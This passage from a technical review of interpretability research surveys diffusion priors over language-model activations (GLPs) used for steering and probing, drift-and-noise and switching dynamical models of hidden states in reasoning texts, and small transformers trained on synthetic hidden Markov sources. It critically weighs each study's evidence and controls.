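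Luo and colleagues tested this correction on steering vectors from 500 SAE features, on vectors for three personas (evil, sycophantic and hallucinating), and on the difference between the average activations for positive and negative texts. With the correction, the generated text expressed the personas and the sentiment more strongly at equal fluency. In one sentiment example, the model was continuing a sentence about newly announced government plans. It wrote a 1 followed by a long string of zeros with plain steering, but wrote about a 1,000-kilometre railway line with the correction. The persona test also showed that a GLP trained on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B works on the chat version.

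The correction helps most when the steering vector is longer than a typical activation, which is when plain steering does the most damage. Even so, the corrected text is not always good. Luo and colleagues asked a model for the solution to a cubic equation while steering it with an SAE feature for proper nouns and dates. Plain steering produced a list of multiple-choice options. With the correction, the model produced an invented history of the equation, including years, which fits the feature's description but does not solve the equation.

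Hinjos and Urcelay examined the correction more closely in ESM-2, which fills in masked amino acids. They masked a tenth of a protein, steered the activations at the masked positions, let the model choose new amino acids there, and repeated this 30 times. They steered proteins both towards and away from hydrophobicity, the tendency to repel water. At a moderate steering strength, the correction increased the difference in hydrophobicity between the two directions from 0.08 to 1.58. The standard deviation among natural proteins is 0.46.

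It is less clear that the correction kept the activations realistic. Strong steering doubled the GLP's loss on an activation, from 0.87 to 1.74, and one pass of the correction brought it back to 0.94, but the same GLP was used both to make the correction and to compute the loss. When Hinjos and Urcelay ran the finished proteins through ESM-2 again, the activations of the corrected ones were no more typical than those of the others. They attributed this to the repeated rewriting, which also left every group of proteins, steered or not, with a poor predicted fold.

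The most useful control was to apply the correction without steering. Rewriting alone made water-loving proteins more hydrophobic (+0.35) and water-repelling ones less so (−0.28), as expected if both drift towards the average. With the correction, both groups became more hydrophobic, by 1.15 and 0.54. Pulling activations towards common ones also pulls the proteins towards the composition that is common in the training data. In a language model, the same pull might favour common topics or a bland style, so a steering experiment needs this control to check whether the steering vector causes the whole effect.

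### Reading the GLP's own neurons

The second use of the GLP is as a source of features. When a lightly noised activation passes through it once, each of its internal neurons, which Luo and colleagues call meta-neurons, outputs a number. They tested these on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether an athlete plays baseball. For each task, they picked the unit that best separated the two answers and measured its AUC on new examples. AUC is the chance of ranking a "yes" above a "no", and guessing scores 0.5. They also trained classifiers on all of a method's units together.

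| Units | Llama-1B, one unit | Llama-1B, all units | Llama-3.1-8B, one unit | Llama-3.1-8B, all units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Residual-stream numbers | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| The language model's MLP neurons | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| Meta-neurons | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Single meta-neurons did best on both models. Llama-1B had 196,608 meta-neurons to choose from and only 16,384 SAE features, which made finding a good meta-neuron more likely, but on Llama-3.1-8B the SAE had more units than the GLP and still did worse. The columns for all units show that the language model's own activations already contained everything the classifiers could use. The GLP added no information, but it gathered into one unit what had been spread over many.

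Hinjos and Urcelay tested this reading. In the smaller of their two protein models, the best meta-neuron beat the best SAE feature on 104 of 110 biological concepts. A linear formula using the SAE's features typically accounted for 76 per cent of the variance in each winning meta-neuron, and on 94 of the 104 concepts, 20 SAE features did as well as the meta-neuron. They conclude that the GLP mostly concentrates information already present in the SAE's features. In the larger model, the SAE did slightly better on continuous properties of whole proteins, such as molecular weight, but the difference was within the margin of error.

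A single number is easier to use than 20, but it doesn't make a meta-neuron's meaning plain. Luo and colleagues looked up the texts that activated some meta-neurons most strongly, as researchers do for ordinary neurons. The baseball meta-neuron had an AUC of 0.99 and responded to sentences about baseball. The best meta-neuron for contradiction between two sentences reached only 0.74, and its top texts include a remark about pollen on a driveway.

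### One vector at a time

Luo and colleagues list three main limitations. The GLP models each token's activation separately, it is not conditioned on other information (such as a description of the text), and it mostly covers a single layer. They did train one GLP on all 16 layers of Llama-1B, with the layer number as an extra input. Its Fréchet distance on the middle layer was 0.66, compared with 0.55 for a GLP trained on that layer alone, so sharing one network among 16 layers made the fit only a little worse.

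This multi-layer model still does not represent how one layer's activations depend on another's. It can produce plausible vectors for layers 7 and 8, but the two will usually belong to unrelated texts. A hidden Markov model, although crude, does give the probability of moving from one state to the next.

Later models mostly take extra inputs as conditions. *UniSteer* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a flow-matching model that also receives a description in words (such as "Be helpful"), the layer and the token's position. To steer, it runs the flow partway back towards noise under one description, then forward again under another. UniSteer had the highest persona scores on all three language models tested, but LoReFT, which is trained separately for each concept, scored higher on fine-grained concepts in the smallest model (0.42 against 0.36). UniSteer and the competing methods were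 trained on data from the same collections as several of the tests. Shi and colleagues did not compare UniSteer with a GLP. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) also uses flows for steering.

UniSteer can also label an activation. It takes the activation partway to noise and back under each candidate description, and chooses the description that gives the smallest error. On Qwen2.5-7B, this method identified toxic text with 85 per cent accuracy, compared with 77 per cent for the best alternative. Unlike a GLP, UniSteer provides labels that people can read. But it can only choose from labels that people have written, whereas a mixture or a hidden Markov model can find a grouping that nobody had thought of.

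### Fit against readability

A close fit is evidence that a model has learned the distribution of activations. A mixture model also divides the activations into regions, so researchers can find which region an activation belongs to and what the other activations in that region have in common. A GLP has no such regions, and what it has learned is stored in up to 3.3 billion weights, which researchers can study only with the methods they were already using on the language model. Lillicrap and Kording's complaint that networks lack a compact explanation therefore applies fully to the GLP.

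Luo and colleagues defend the approach by arguing that a GLP becomes more useful as its fit improves. As the loss fell, both steering and single-unit probing improved with no sign of levelling off, so researchers can expect better tools from more computation. The evidence is good as far as it goes, but they chose favourable conditions for both trends. The steering trend covers only strong steering, where the GLP helps most. The probing trend uses half-noised inputs, because it was less clean with the lightly noised inputs used for the scores in the table. All the models also belong to one family, in which more computation meant larger networks and more training as well as lower loss, so it is hard to say whether the better fit itself caused the improvement. The trends also cover only usefulness for steering and detection. Nobody has shown that the GLP becomes easier to understand as it grows,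 and a larger network would normally be harder to understand.

A GLP could still help to judge more readable models. For a Gaussian mixture, the best prediction of ε − h has an exact formula, as in the example with the outputs 2 and −2. Someone could therefore fit a mixture of factor analyzers to the same layer of Llama-1B, compute its diffusion loss, and compare it with the 1.57 for independent neurons and the roughly 0.76 that the largest GLP should reach. A mixture with a loss of 0.8 would capture nearly all the structure that the GLP captures, while one with a loss of 1.3 would miss about two-thirds of it, which would make its regions much less trustworthy.

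## Switching and random-motion models of language-model hidden states

Luo and colleagues' diffusion model learns only which activation vectors are likely. The models in this section describe how one vector changes into the next. Each divides this change into a drift, the average motion from a given position, and a diffusion, the random spread around that average. Some models follow a token through the layers, while others follow a text from sentence to sentence and add latent states, each with its own rule of motion.

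### A token's path through the layers

Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, cut Thoreau's *Walden* into chunks of 50 tokens and ran thousands of them through GPT-2 medium, an early language model with 24 layers. They recorded the last token's residual-stream vector after every layer. The vectors after one layer form a cloud that is longer in some directions than in others, and the cloud turns and stretches from layer to layer. They used this motion to predict individual vectors:

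x(t + τ) = R(t + τ) · Λ(t, τ) · R(t)ᵀ · x(t) + w(t, τ)

Here t is the layer and τ is the number of layers ahead being predicted. R(t)ᵀ expresses the vector in terms of the cloud's axes at layer t, Λ scales each coordinate by as much as the cloud stretches along that axis, and R(t + τ) rotates the result to the later cloud's axes. The noise w is Gaussian and equally strong in every direction, with variance 0.64 · e^(0.18(t + τ)), which grows by about 20 per cent per layer. Sarfati and colleagues stress that the noise represents only the linear rule's errors.

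A linear classifier distinguished the predicted clouds from the real ones with only 50 to 60 per cent accuracy. This is weak evidence for the rule, because it maps one cloud's axes and lengths exactly onto the other's, so the predicted cloud would have the right shape even if every vector landed in the wrong place within it. The noise is more informative. Its variance depends on the target layer and not on how many layers the prediction skips, so the rule is about as wrong one layer ahead as ten layers ahead. If the errors came from independent random changes at each layer, predictions one layer ahead would be much more accurate than predictions ten layers ahead.

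There is firmer evidence that only some of the directions matter much. Keeping only the 256 strongest of the 1,024 directions after each layer gave outputs whose KL divergence from the originals was about a tenth of that between outputs for unrelated texts. The linear rule also worked on Llama 2 7B and, except at the last layer, on Mistral 7B and two small Llama 3.2 models. It failed on a GPT-2 with random weights, so the pattern comes from training.

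### Is the drift linear?

Quemy (2026), in *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear*, tested the linear assumption on Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, two small open models. The paths in this study are averages. For a vocabulary token such as "dog", Quemy took every position where "dog" comes next and averaged the residual-stream vectors there, separately at each depth. For Pythia-160M, 25,000 Wikipedia articles gave 25,268 paths of 13 points each. After projecting them onto 16 directions, Quemy fitted a Langevin equation, which physicists use for a particle jostled by a fluid:

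z_{ℓ+1} = z_ℓ + a_ℓ(z_ℓ) + √D_ℓ(z_ℓ) · ξ

where a is the drift, D the covariance of the noise and ξ a fresh draw from a standard Gaussian. The drift came in three versions. The affine version is one matrix plus an offset, the quadratic version adds products of pairs of coordinates, and the local version averages the steps of the 64 nearest tokens.

On held-out tokens, the quadratic drift beat the affine one at all 12 transitions of Pythia-160M and all 24 of Pythia-410M. It explained a median of 0.83 of the variance on both models, compared with 0.69 and 0.76 for the affine drift. The local version beat the affine one at 11 of 12 transitions.

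Most of the apparent curvature comes from the shape of the cloud of vectors, so these wins don't show that the layers themselves bend the paths. Quemy's control was an artificial flow that applies an affine map to the real vectors in all 768 dimensions. When this flow was viewed through the same 16 directions, the quadratic drift again won all 12 transitions, with 88 per cent of its margin on the real data. When a Gaussian cloud replaced the real vectors, it won none. The cloud's shape matters because the 16 visible coordinates predict the other 752 nonlinearly, and those 752 affect the next step.

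At full width, about 3 per cent of the step was non-affine for a path averaged over contexts, compared with a median of 17 per cent for individual vectors. Averaging removes most of what each layer does differently in different contexts. The paper's title is therefore right about the individual tokens that the network processes, but barely right about the averages used in most of the paper.

The noise was also correlated between directions and changed with position, unlike in Sarfati and colleagues' version. In likelihood comparisons, the form of the noise mattered as much as the drift. An affine drift with correlated noise beat the local drift with uncorrelated noise at 8 of 12 transitions.

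### Does the drift lead to crowded regions?

In some physical systems, the drift and the density p of the particles are related by

a(x) = D(x) · ∇log p(x)

where ∇log p(x) points in the direction in which the density rises fastest. If this held for a language model, each layer would push tokens towards crowded regions, and a good model of the density would also explain the motion.

Quemy estimated the density gradient at each token from its 48 nearest neighbours and measured the cosine between that gradient and the token's actual step. The average cosine was 0.008 lower than in a shuffled baseline, which paired each step with another token's gradient. On an artificial process that obeys the formula, the same method gave a cosine 0.90 above the shuffled baseline, so it could have detected the relation.

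As long as the unknown matrix D allows some noise in every direction, it can turn the drift away from the gradient only by less than 90 degrees, so their dot product must be positive. The dot product was positive for every token in the controls, but for only 48 per cent of tokens in the real flow, compared with 49 per cent after shuffling. This result rules out the density explanation for these two models.

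A model in which the drift runs downhill on a fitted height function recovered between 55 and 96 per cent of what the quadratic drift explained. The rest of the drift circulates, which purely downhill motion cannot do. Some of this circulation may come from the projection to 16 dimensions, since an artificial flow with no rotation at full width showed up to 23 per cent circulation after projection. Quemy did not identify what the height represents.

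### Noise that a token keeps

A complete law of motion should generate whole paths. Quemy started held-out tokens at their real first positions and applied the fitted law 12 times, with fresh noise at each step. The simulated tokens ended up too close together. Their spread was 0.53 times the real spread in the middle of the network and about a quarter of it after the final step. When each simulated token reused the leftover steps of one real token instead of fresh noise, the spread was between 0.93 and 1.19 times the real spread at every layer except the last.

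Part of what the equation treats as new noise at each layer is therefore a fixed property of the token that persists across layers. Hidden Markov models of clustered activity fail in a similar way when the clusters discard details that the network keeps. Some of this persistence may be measurement error, because each token's average position is estimated from the same contexts at every layer. For a token that appears only five times, the error in that average is about 40 per cent of the typical distance between tokens.

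### Switching between rules of motion

The second kind of model follows the sentences of a chain of thought, the text in which a language model works through a problem before answering. Some of the randomness here is real, because each randomly drawn token becomes part of the network's next input.

Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, collected about 9,800 such texts from eight language models and recorded one final-layer vector h per sentence. They fitted a switching linear dynamical system:

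h_{t+1} = h_t + V(M_s · Vᵀh_t + b_s) + ε, with ε drawn from N(0, Σ_s)

The 40 directions in V account for about half of the variance. The latent state s changes from sentence to sentence as a Markov chain, and it determines the matrix M, the offset b and the noise covariance Σ. Unlike in an ordinary hidden Markov model, where each state has its own typical activity, each state here has its own rule for how the activity changes.

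A single linear rule left errors that formed several clusters, so the paper uses four states, each with its own rule. This raised the share of variance explained on held-out texts from 0.51 to 0.68. A separate comparison in the paper shows a similar gain, from 0.58 with one state to 0.74 with four. To predict the next vector, the model averages the four rules, weighted by the probability of each state. The prediction formula uses only the sentences so far, but according to the paper, the probabilities were computed with the forward-backward algorithm, which also uses later sentences. If later sentences were included, the weights depended on the step being predicted, and part of the gain may be automatic.

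A model fitted to Llama-2-70B's hidden states on school mathematics explained 73% of the variance on that task and 65% on general-knowledge questions. When applied to Mistral-7B on the mathematics task, it explained 48%. This last figure is hard to interpret because Llama's vectors have 8,192 numbers and Mistral's have 4,096, and the main directions in the two networks need not correspond.

In the most practical experiment, on misinformation, Carson and Reisizadeh inserted misleading prompts into about half of some 3,000 texts by Llama-2-70B and Gemma-7B, and asked the models along the way whether they believed the false claim. A three-state model predicted whether a model would end up affirming the claim with 88 and 85 per cent accuracy, compared with 55 and 52 per cent for a single linear rule. However, the comparison lacks the natural baseline. Knowing only whether a text contained misleading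 prompts might predict the outcome nearly as well.

### Base models and their reasoning versions

*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (Harrasse, Lan and colleagues, 2026) uses switching models to study what training for reasoning changes inside a network. It compares Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with versions distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen2.5-32B with its reasoning counterpart QwQ-32B. The language models answered questions from three mathematics collections (GSM8K, MATH-500 and SVAMP) and the broader MMLU-Pro.

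Each fit uses one layer and one vector per sentence, taken at the sentence's last token. In Llama-3.1-8B, a sentence of 25 tokens produces about 3.3 million residual-stream numbers, of which the fit uses 4,096. An encoder called CEBRA, originally developed for brain recordings, then compresses this vector to a shorter one, z. Its training minimises

−log [ exp(z·z⁺/τ) / ( exp(z·z⁺/τ) + Σ exp(z·z⁻/τ) ) ]

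where z⁺ comes from a neighbouring sentence in the same answer, each z⁻ comes from a distant sentence or another answer, and τ now sets how sharply the loss separates the two. The loss is low when neighbouring sentences have similar vectors and the others do not. The switching model then describes z:

z_{t+1} = A_s · z_t + b_s + ε, with ε drawn from N(0, Σ_s)

P(next state = j | present state = i) = T_ij

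This is a generative model of the encoder's output and not of the activations, since the encoder discards most of what was in them.

Suppose z is a single number, now equal to 2. State A multiplies it by 0.9, state B halves it and adds 3, and both add Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. The last step was in state A, and the probability of staying there is 0.8. If the next value is 2.5, state A's prediction is off by 0.7 and state B's by 1.5. Weighting the two Gaussian densities by 0.8 and 0.2 gives a 91 per cent probability that the new step was also in state A.

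Harrasse and colleagues fitted the model by expectation-maximisation. The maximisation step fits each state's A and b by least squares, giving more weight to sentences that probably belong to that state. They also added 1 to every expected transition count, which pulls the transition probabilities towards being equal, although they describe it as a way to encourage persistence. Removing the added counts changed almost nothing.

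### Choosing the number of states

More states nearly always raise the likelihood, so Harrasse and colleagues chose their number K with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = −2 · log-likelihood + n · log N

where n is the number of free parameters and N the number of observations. The best K is the one with the lowest BIC. For an encoder that outputs d numbers,

n = K(K − 1) + K(d² + d + d(d + 1)/2)

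The first term counts transition probabilities and the second counts each state's matrix, offset and covariance. With d = 8, going from four states to five adds 116 parameters. With 10,000 sentences, the fifth state is worth adding if it raises the log-likelihood by at least 534, or 0.05 per sentence. With 1,000 sentences, the required increase is 0.40 per sentence.

This affects the comparison because reasoning models usually write much longer answers, so BIC can select more states for them just because there is more text. Extra states can also reflect a single nonlinear rule rather than switching, since several linear pieces can approximate a curve. Harrasse and colleagues compared their switching models with a single linear rule but not with a single nonlinear one, such as Quemy's quadratic drift.

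### When data can determine the states

A model is identifiable if two different settings of its parameters can't produce the same distribution of data. Renaming the states doesn't change that distribution, so a switching model can be identifiable only up to relabelling. Balsells-Rodas, Wang and Li (2023), in *On the Identifiability of Switching Dynamical Systems*, proved identifiability in this sense for a broad family of switching models with Gaussian steps. The proof requires that any two states have different rules for at least some positions, and that the mean and covariance be analytic functions of the position, a strict form of smoothness that polynomials satisfy. If the moving vector is observed only through another function, the data determine it only up to an affine map. *End-to-End Identifiable Recurrent Switching Dynamical Systems* (2026) proves a related result, in which the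 data again determine each state's rule up to relabelling.

Harrasse and colleagues give a version of the theorem for their own model. It assumes that every transition has nonzero probability, that the states follow different rules, that the number of states is known, and that the effect of a wrong guess about the starting state soon fades. Its most important assumption is that such a model really generated the data, which they explicitly don't claim of language models. The theorem also starts from the encoder's output, so it doesn't show whether another encoder would have led to the same states.

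They also prove that the assumption about the number of states has a practical consequence. If K is too large, the data do not determine persistence. For example, a state that continues with probability 0.9 can be replaced with two clones that share its rule and alternate at random, so that each continues with probability 0.45. The data have exactly the same distribution, but the measured persistence is halved.

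### More states or longer stays

The main results compare each base model with its reasoning version. Persistence is the share of pairs of consecutive sentences in the same state. The effective number of states gives less weight to rarely used states. Transition structure is the average total variation distance between each row of the transition table and a row of equal probabilities. The last column below is computed from the first two.

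| Model pair | Effective states | Persistence | Transition structure | Persistence minus 1/states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.60 → 4.65 | 0.70 → 0.82 | 0.48 → 0.60 | 0.48 → 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 2.60 → 5.30 | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.39 → 0.61 | 0.40 → 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.00 → 5.80 | 0.78 → 0.77 | 0.43 → 0.58 | 0.45 → 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-32B / QwQ-32B | 5.25 → 5.59 | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.55 → 0.60 | 0.55 → 0.61 |

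Transition structure rose in all four pairs, and Harrasse and colleagues treat this as their most consistent finding, but the measure adds almost nothing to the other two. A row's distance from equal probabilities is the total amount by which its entries above 1/K exceed 1/K. If the probability of staying is the only entry above 1/K, the distance is that probability minus 1/K. The last column shows that this difference matches all eight values to within 0.02. The measure therefore captures almost nothing about where a model goes when it leaves a state, which is what one would expect "transition structure" to mean.

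In the Llama and 32-billion-parameter pairs, the reasoning model stayed in its states longer. In the two smaller Qwen pairs, persistence hardly changed (it fell slightly in one), but BIC selected about twice as many states.

With five states for every model, persistence was higher in the reasoning version in all 12 combinations of the three smaller pairs and four question collections. It also stayed higher when the encoder was trained on random pairs of sentences from the same answer, so the encoder's bias towards neighbouring sentences does not explain the difference. Accuracy does not explain it either. On 1,116 problems that both versions of Qwen2.5-14B solved, the average probability of staying in the same state was 0.71 for the base model and 0.90 for the reasoning model. But the clone result is a problem for these comparisons. BIC selected about three states for the base Qwen models,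 so fitting five may have split some states and lowered their persistence. The Llama pair is better evidence because its two versions had about the same number of states when that number was not fixed in advance.

Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 100,000 of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning texts increased the number of states but reduced persistence, which also complicates the claim in the paper's title. The paper suggests that reinforcement learning creates persistence by rewarding strategies that stay coherent over many steps. However, the three distilled models learned by imitating R1's text, not through reinforcement learning.

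The activations also come from different texts, since each model processed its own answers. A model that spends ten sentences checking a result will seem more persistent than one that spends one, even if the two models' layers treat any given sentence the same way. Running the base model on the reasoning model's text would separate the effect of the text from that of the network.

The states partly match the roles of sentences in the text, which Harrasse and colleagues labelled using a language model. In the reasoning version of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, one state contained 78 per cent of the sentences that expressed uncertainty and 68 per cent of those that checked earlier work.

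### Testing the chain and the order of sentences

A first-order Markov chain must satisfy the Chapman-Kolmogorov equation, under which the table of two-step transition probabilities equals the one-step table multiplied by itself. If there are two states and each continues from one sentence to the next with probability 0.8, the chance of being in the same state two sentences later should be 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A higher observed value would mean that the next state depends on more than the present one.

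For the reasoning models, the observed two-step tables were usually closer to this prediction than tables from randomly reordered states. The base models gave more mixed results. This comparison can show that a state depends on earlier states, but not that it depends only on the most recent one. In a second check, BIC favored the first-order chain over one that depends on the last two states in most runs of the reasoning models. With five states, the second-order chain has 80 more parameters, so BIC would favor the first-order chain even if the earlier state had a modest effect. The state labels also come from a model that assumes a first-order chain, which makes the label sequences more likely to look first-order.

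To test whether sentence order matters, Harrasse and colleagues shuffled the encoded vectors within each answer and refitted the switching model. For the reasoning version of Qwen2.5-14B on GSM8K, the average stay in a state fell from 8.0 sentences to 3.0, and the switching model's gain in explained variance over a single linear rule fell from +0.061 to −0.349. The gain became negative in every setting.

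This shows that the states do more than sort sentences into types regardless of order. It does not favour sudden switches over gradual change, because an answer that moved smoothly from setting up the problem to stating the result would also lose its pattern when shuffled.

The unshuffled gains are small, between 0.035 and 0.116. In all six comparisons on GSM8K and MATH-500, the base model's gain was larger than the reasoning model's. If training for reasoning had made switching more important, one would expect the reasoning model's gain to be larger.

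### Changing the labels, the network or the choice of answer

Only one of the two experiments that Harrasse and colleagues call causal interventions changes the network. In the other, the "state-swap", they swapped the fitted states' rules, so that sentences assigned to one state followed another's rule. Prediction became much worse, especially in later layers, which shows that the fitted rules differ. The network's activations stayed the same, so the test can't show that the network uses the states.

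The transplant does change the network. Every 20 tokens, a program encodes the base model's current activation and assigns it to the nearest state of the reasoning model. It picks the most probable next state, k*, and computes the change

Δz = Σₖ (qₖ − pₖ)(Aₖz + bₖ)

where p contains the ordinary transition probabilities and q the same probabilities after the odds of k* have been multiplied by about 3,000. A linear decoder turns Δz into a change to the activation, with a fixed maximum length.

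They tried this on problems that the base model had failed eight times out of eight. With the transplant, at least one of eight new attempts succeeded on 22 to 60 per cent of the problems, depending on the model and the collection. The baseline is zero only because of how they chose the problems. A model that solves a problem in 10 per cent of attempts has a 43 per cent chance of failing eight times in a row, and then a 57 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in the next eight. The paper doesn't report results for a second set of attempts without the transplant, or for a random nudge of the same size, so the transplant may have had no effect on accuracy.

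The nudge also probably doesn't carry a reasoning strategy. States persist with a probability of about 0.8, so the most probable next state is usually the current one, and the program mostly pushes the model to stay in it. The nudge also acts at the last layer, where a change can affect the rest of the answer only through the choice of the next token. A better test would be to push a middle layer towards a different state and see whether the model starts behaving as that state predicts, for example by checking its work.

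The third experiment, PrefixGuard, uses the states to choose between answers. It starts four answers, stops each at a quarter of the token budget and continues the one with the best score. The score rewards likely transitions and penalises time in states that often preceded wrong answers. The comparison method, self-consistency, samples several answers and takes the most common one. On hard problems, PrefixGuard beat it in 11 of 12 settings, with an average gain of 4.5 percentage points across all 12. The largest gain, 12.5 points, came from a set of 21 problems on which self-consistency scored 87.5 per cent with a standard deviation of 21.7 between runs. The gain was larger than both methods' standard deviations in only three of the 11 settings.

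The consistent direction suggests that PrefixGuard is somewhat useful, but this is weak evidence about how the network works. The score also includes a measure of reasoning quality taken directly from the encoded vectors, so the states may not be responsible for the gain. Much simpler measures can also identify good answers. In *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, Furuya and Tanimura (2026) measured how far activations move between consecutive tokens, giving more weight to the layers that change the vector most. Their method has no latent states and needs no training, yet it separated right from wrong answers well in reasoning models, especially on mathematics. Answer length was also a competitive predictor. PrefixGuard would need to beat both to show that the switching model adds something.

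## Experiments in which the true hidden states are known

Researchers could not check the states inferred by the switching models of reasoning texts against known true states. To make that check possible, they can define an HMM, sample sequences of symbols from it, and train a network to predict each next symbol. They then compare the states they recover from the network's activations with the states that produced the sequences.

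In these experiments, a source HMM with a known transition table generates the training data. The experimenter then recovers a second chain by clustering the network's activations and counting how often one cluster follows another. The network receives only symbols, so it need not contain a copy of the source HMM. Even if the recovered chain matches the source, something other than training may have caused the match.

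### Four states and six symbols

The source in X's *Markovian Circuit Tracing* has four states, six symbols and this transition table:

| From | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 | To 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The experiment has three versions, which differ only in how clearly the symbols reveal the state. State 1 emits its most common symbol 78 per cent of the time in the easy version, 45 per cent in the medium one and 24 per cent in the hard one. For each version, X trained five two-layer transformers from different random seeds, 15 in all, on 1,200 sequences of 40 symbols. Training stopped once the loss came within 0.02 nats per symbol of an exact Bayesian predictor that knows the source. (A nat is the unit of information with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.)

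The activation vector at each position carries information only about earlier symbols, so any estimate of the current state is partly a guess. The exact predictor's best guess is right 56 per cent of the time in the easy version, 52 per cent in the medium one and 38 per cent in the hard one. Always guessing state 3, the most common state, would be right about 37 per cent of the time.

### Recovering the transition table

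X ran K-means with four clusters on activations from a separate set of sequences, and used the true state labels to match the clusters to the four states. Someone studying a real language model would not have these labels or know the number of states. He then counted transitions between clusters on held-out sequences and averaged the KL divergence from each row of the true transition table to the recovered row. He repeated the procedure with two controls. One used a transformer of the same design with random, untrained weights, and the other shuffled the recovered labels to destroy their order.

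| Version | Trained | Untrained | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Hard | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

Lower scores are better, and a table with 0.25 in every cell would score 0.367. The clusters therefore recover much of the true table in the easy version, some of it in the medium version and none in the hard one. A sparse autoencoder did not improve recovery in any version. With a second transition table, in which the states tend to follow one another in a cycle, the scores again worsened from easy (0.158) to medium (0.324) to hard (0.466, worse than random labels). X reports no untrained control for the second table.

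### Why the untrained network does so well

In the easy version, training made a difference of only 0.006, well within the variation between seeds, so good recovery there is no evidence that the network learned anything about the states. In the medium version, the trained network did better in all five seeds, by 0.049 on average.

Untrained networks can produce sensible clusters because they pass on information about their input. In *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*, Kolen (1994) fed strings from a small artificial grammar to recurrent networks with random weights. The hidden vectors clustered by grammar state without any training. Each step of such a network shrinks the space of hidden vectors and moves it to a place that depends on the newest letter, so strings with the same recent letters end up close together. The last two letters determine the state in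 this grammar, so grouping strings by their recent letters also groups them by state.

From the published tables, one can check how far the same explanation applies to the transformers. A simple rule ignores the network and labels each position by the latest symbol alone. In the easy version, it assigns symbols 1 and 2 to state 1, symbol 3 to state 2, symbol 4 to state 3, and symbols 5 and 6 to state 4. Its transition score works out at about 0.10, slightly better than the trained network's. In the medium version, a similar rule scores about 0.19, again better than the trained network, and labels 43 per cent of positions correctly, the same share as the network's clusters. So the medium result doesn't require a network that tracks hidden states. Training may only have moved symbols with similar implications closer together, which would help K-means group them.

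X did include a control based on visible history, which ran K-means on the last four symbols. This control scored 1.03 in the easy version, far worse than chance. But K-means gives all four symbols equal weight, so the result is weak evidence about a network whose vectors mostly reflect the latest symbol.

The training was also very short. With 1,200 sequences in batches of 256 and at most 30 passes through the data, each network received at most 150 weight updates. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, trained similar small transformers for 10 million updates. A network whose weights have barely changed from their random starting values will resemble an untrained one, so the comparison might look different after longer training.

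SAEs have the same problem as clusters. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that SAEs trained on randomly initialised language models can yield features that score as interpretable. SAEs may still find something extra in trained models, but according to the paper, a good average score doesn't establish that they do.

### Order, swaps and forced states

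X also tested whether the recovered labels behave like a Markov chain. The first-order gain is how much knowing the current label improves prediction of the next one, measured in nats. The second-order gain is the further improvement from also knowing the previous label.

Two other tests changed activations inside the network. The swap test replaced the activation vector at one position with a vector from another sequence and measured the KL divergence between the outputs before and after. If vectors in the same cluster are functionally equivalent, swapping in a vector from the same cluster should change the output less than swapping in one from another cluster. The forcing test replaced the vector with a cluster's centre and measured how far the resulting output was from the symbol probabilities of the matching true state.

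| Measure | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order gain | 0.104 | 0.032 | 0.0004 |
| Second-order gain | 0.011 | 0.005 | below 0 |
| Swap, same cluster | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Swap, different cluster | 0.236 | 0.080 | 0.003 |
| Difference between swaps | 0.227 | 0.072 | 0.002 |
| Forcing, no change | 0.785 | 0.385 | 0.0393 |
| Forcing, right centre | 0.323 | 0.188 | 0.0223 |
| Forcing, wrong centre | 0.938 | 0.394 | 0.0228 |

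The true states would have a first-order gain of about 0.32 and a second-order gain of zero. The easy clusters have a third of that first-order gain, and their small second-order gain shows that the next label depends slightly on more than the present one. A first-order chain is a fair approximation to the sequence of easy labels, but those labels are much less predictable than the true states they represent.

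In the easy and medium versions, forcing the right centre brought the output closer to the target, but forcing a wrong one did not. Even with the right centre, a sizeable divergence remained. This is expected because a centre averages over positions where the state was uncertain, so it represents "probably state 1" better than "certainly state 1".

These interventions provide limited evidence about the mechanism. The paper makes them at "resid_post_1", which is probably the output of the second and last layer, since such numbering usually starts at zero. Copying a whole vector there copies the other sequence's prediction. The swap test would then measure only whether sequences in the same cluster lead to similar predictions, which one could check without intervening. Swapping the vectors after the first layer would be more informative, because the second layer would still process them.

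### What went wrong in the hard version

X suggests that in the hard version the networks may hold a smoother representation, without four reusable regions. A simpler possibility is that they learned nothing about the order of the symbols. All four states have similar symbol probabilities, so even knowing the true state exactly would lower the loss by only about 0.019 nats compared with always predicting the overall symbol frequencies. A network that ignored the sequence would therefore have met the stopping rule of 0.02 nats, and the hard networks stopped at 0.019 on average.

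The forcing scores support the same conclusion. Averaged over the four states, the overall symbol frequencies are about 0.018 from the target, closer than the output after forcing the right centre (0.0223). The hard version therefore provides little evidence about how a well-trained transformer represents states that are difficult to infer. A stricter stopping rule, requiring the transformer to achieve a fixed share of the exact predictor's gain from context, would make the three versions comparable.

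All of the results come from tiny networks, with only five seeds per version. X examined one site and ran the forcing test at a single position. He states that the results support no claim about language models.

### A belief that moves by degrees

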